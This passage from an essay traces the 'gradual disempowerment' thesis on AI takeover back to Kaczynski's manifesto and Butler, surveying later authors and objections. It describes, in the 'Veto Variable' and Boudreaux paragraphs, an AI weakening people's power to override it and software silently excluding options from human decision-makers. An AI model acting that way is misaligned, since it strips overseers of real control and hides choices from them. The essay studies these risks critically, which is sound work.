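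Chin's historical example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell abruptly and recovered in less than half an hour. The shift to automated trading had taken years. Critch and Russell use the same example and point out that people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage. So the crash shows that a gradual change can have a sudden effect, but it is weak evidence that people would lose control permanently.

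The version closest to the machine-control branch is *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), by Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp. It predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy. As AI outperforms people in more areas of life, Krook expects a tipping point after which it makes no sense to rely on human decisions, creativity, care or even leadership. People may then lose those skills. Krook presents his argument as in line with gradual disempowerment, but it relies largely on people losing skills, where Kulveit and co-authors rely more on people becoming superfluous.

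Krook also expects people's abilities to decline, a possibility Kaczynski leaves out. In Kaczynski's paragraph 173, society's decisions grow too complex for people whose abilities stay the same. In Krook's version, people might become unable to make decisions they can make today. The colonoscopy evidence, which is mixed, bears more directly on Krook's version than on Kaczynski's.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, also comes very close to the passage when it briefly warns that AI systems would not need to plot for influence if people "freely handed over" what the systems would otherwise have to take. Kaczynski would probably have objected to "freely", because he denied that people would voluntarily turn power over to machines. The disagreement may be mostly about wording, since in his account people freely hand over many decisions without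 choosing the combined result.

### Restatements and objections since 2025

Later writers have given the process a different cause. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that the main cause is speed. If AI systems allocate resources quickly, human deliberation begins to look like a wasteful delay, and institutions have a reason to remove it. The paper rejects the idea that managing officials' attention better would solve this. The paper is right that a faster competitor puts pressure on a slow committee, but some decisions, such as changing a constitution, are slow on purpose, and institutions have long kept them that way.

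Disempowerment might not require competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with no rivals and no harmful goal could leave people with formal authority but no real influence. If the system aims at people's welfare, their power to override it can count as a drawback, because an override may interrupt something that would have helped them. Reducing that power might then improve the system's results with little loss of measured welfare. This resembles Kaczynski's "good shepherds", with a machine in place of the elite, but it differs from the drift because one agent has a reason to weaken human control.

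Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, describes a process closer to the drift in the manifesto. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he says that each decision to delegate may make sense, but that thousands or millions of them leave no human really deciding anything. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon identified three ways this could happen. People could drop out of a decision, AI systems could become members of the group that decides, or AI could choose which options people see.

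Boudreaux considers the last of these the most subtle. A hospital board might vote on every budget and never learn that the software had left out the cheapest plan. The earlier test of planting bad recommendations to see whether an executive catches them would not reveal this, because the problem is a missing option. Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. Someone would also have to search independently for options the software had excluded.

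Some recent accounts combine the two branches. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, a late 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a hypothetical company whose AI does almost everything better than people, so its owners profit by taking their "hands off the wheel". The writer thinks that if this happened throughout the economy, markets might serve machines more than people. A few people might gain extraordinary power, or everyone might lose power together. He also allows that machines that valued people highly might make people much better off, which Kaczynski didn't consider for the machine-control branch.

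CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* explains the thesis to a general audience. It warns of users who become thoughtless "approvers" as their skills and knowledge deteriorate, which is an example of dependence. It then imagines a hammer factory where people are superfluous because robots replace the workers and AI agents run the business. General readers may therefore mistake the two arguments for one, but preserving people's skills and knowledge would not by itself give the factory a reason to employ them.

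In a February 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit had already complained that people discussing the thesis kept moving the hard part of the problem somewhere else. They might expect the state to correct the economy, for instance, without explaining what would keep the state on their side. Others expected future AI to solve the problem. His complaint is fair when nobody says which institution will hold firm. But relying on one institution to repair another is not always an evasion, as the invented example with 90 points of influence showed.

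Trustworthy AI advisers could tell people how to avoid losing influence, and might be as capable as the systems replacing people. They would help a great deal with the complexity described in paragraph 173, because they could explain decisions that people couldn't work out alone. They would help less with people becoming superfluous, since an unemployed islander with excellent legal advice would still need a court willing to enforce his rights. Such advisers are therefore most useful early, while people have enough power to act on what they learn.

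Jedlička's objection, that people would organise against the process, applies to most of these versions. It is probably weakest against the version in which people are not shown some of their options, because they cannot easily protest about choices they don't know they have.

### Whether the manifesto influenced the thesis

Neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor Critch and Russell's *TASRA* cites Kaczynski or Joy, although *TASRA* traces worries about advanced AI back to Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines* (1863).

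A missing citation doesn't rule out influence. A writer may prefer not to cite a murderer, or may have read Joy's article years ago and forgotten where the idea came from. Shared wording would be better evidence. It could even indicate which printed version a writer had read, because the versions differ slightly. A writer who quoted "more of their decisions", for example, probably copied it from Kurzweil or Joy. But Kulveit and co-authors do not quote any version of the passage.

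The shared ideas also appear in a letter Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, 132 years before the manifesto. He claimed that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day. He expected machines to treat people much as people treat horses and dogs, and to look after them well. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

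Each text lacks the other's most distinctive ideas. Kulveit and co-authors do not use the concept of the power process, and the passage contains no theory of implicit alignment. Writers who thought about the same problem, or who inherited the same older ideas, could easily have produced this pattern without one reading the other. Pessimists Archive calls Kaczynski an "AI doomer", which shows that people have noticed a resemblance but is not evidence that today's researchers got their arguments from him.
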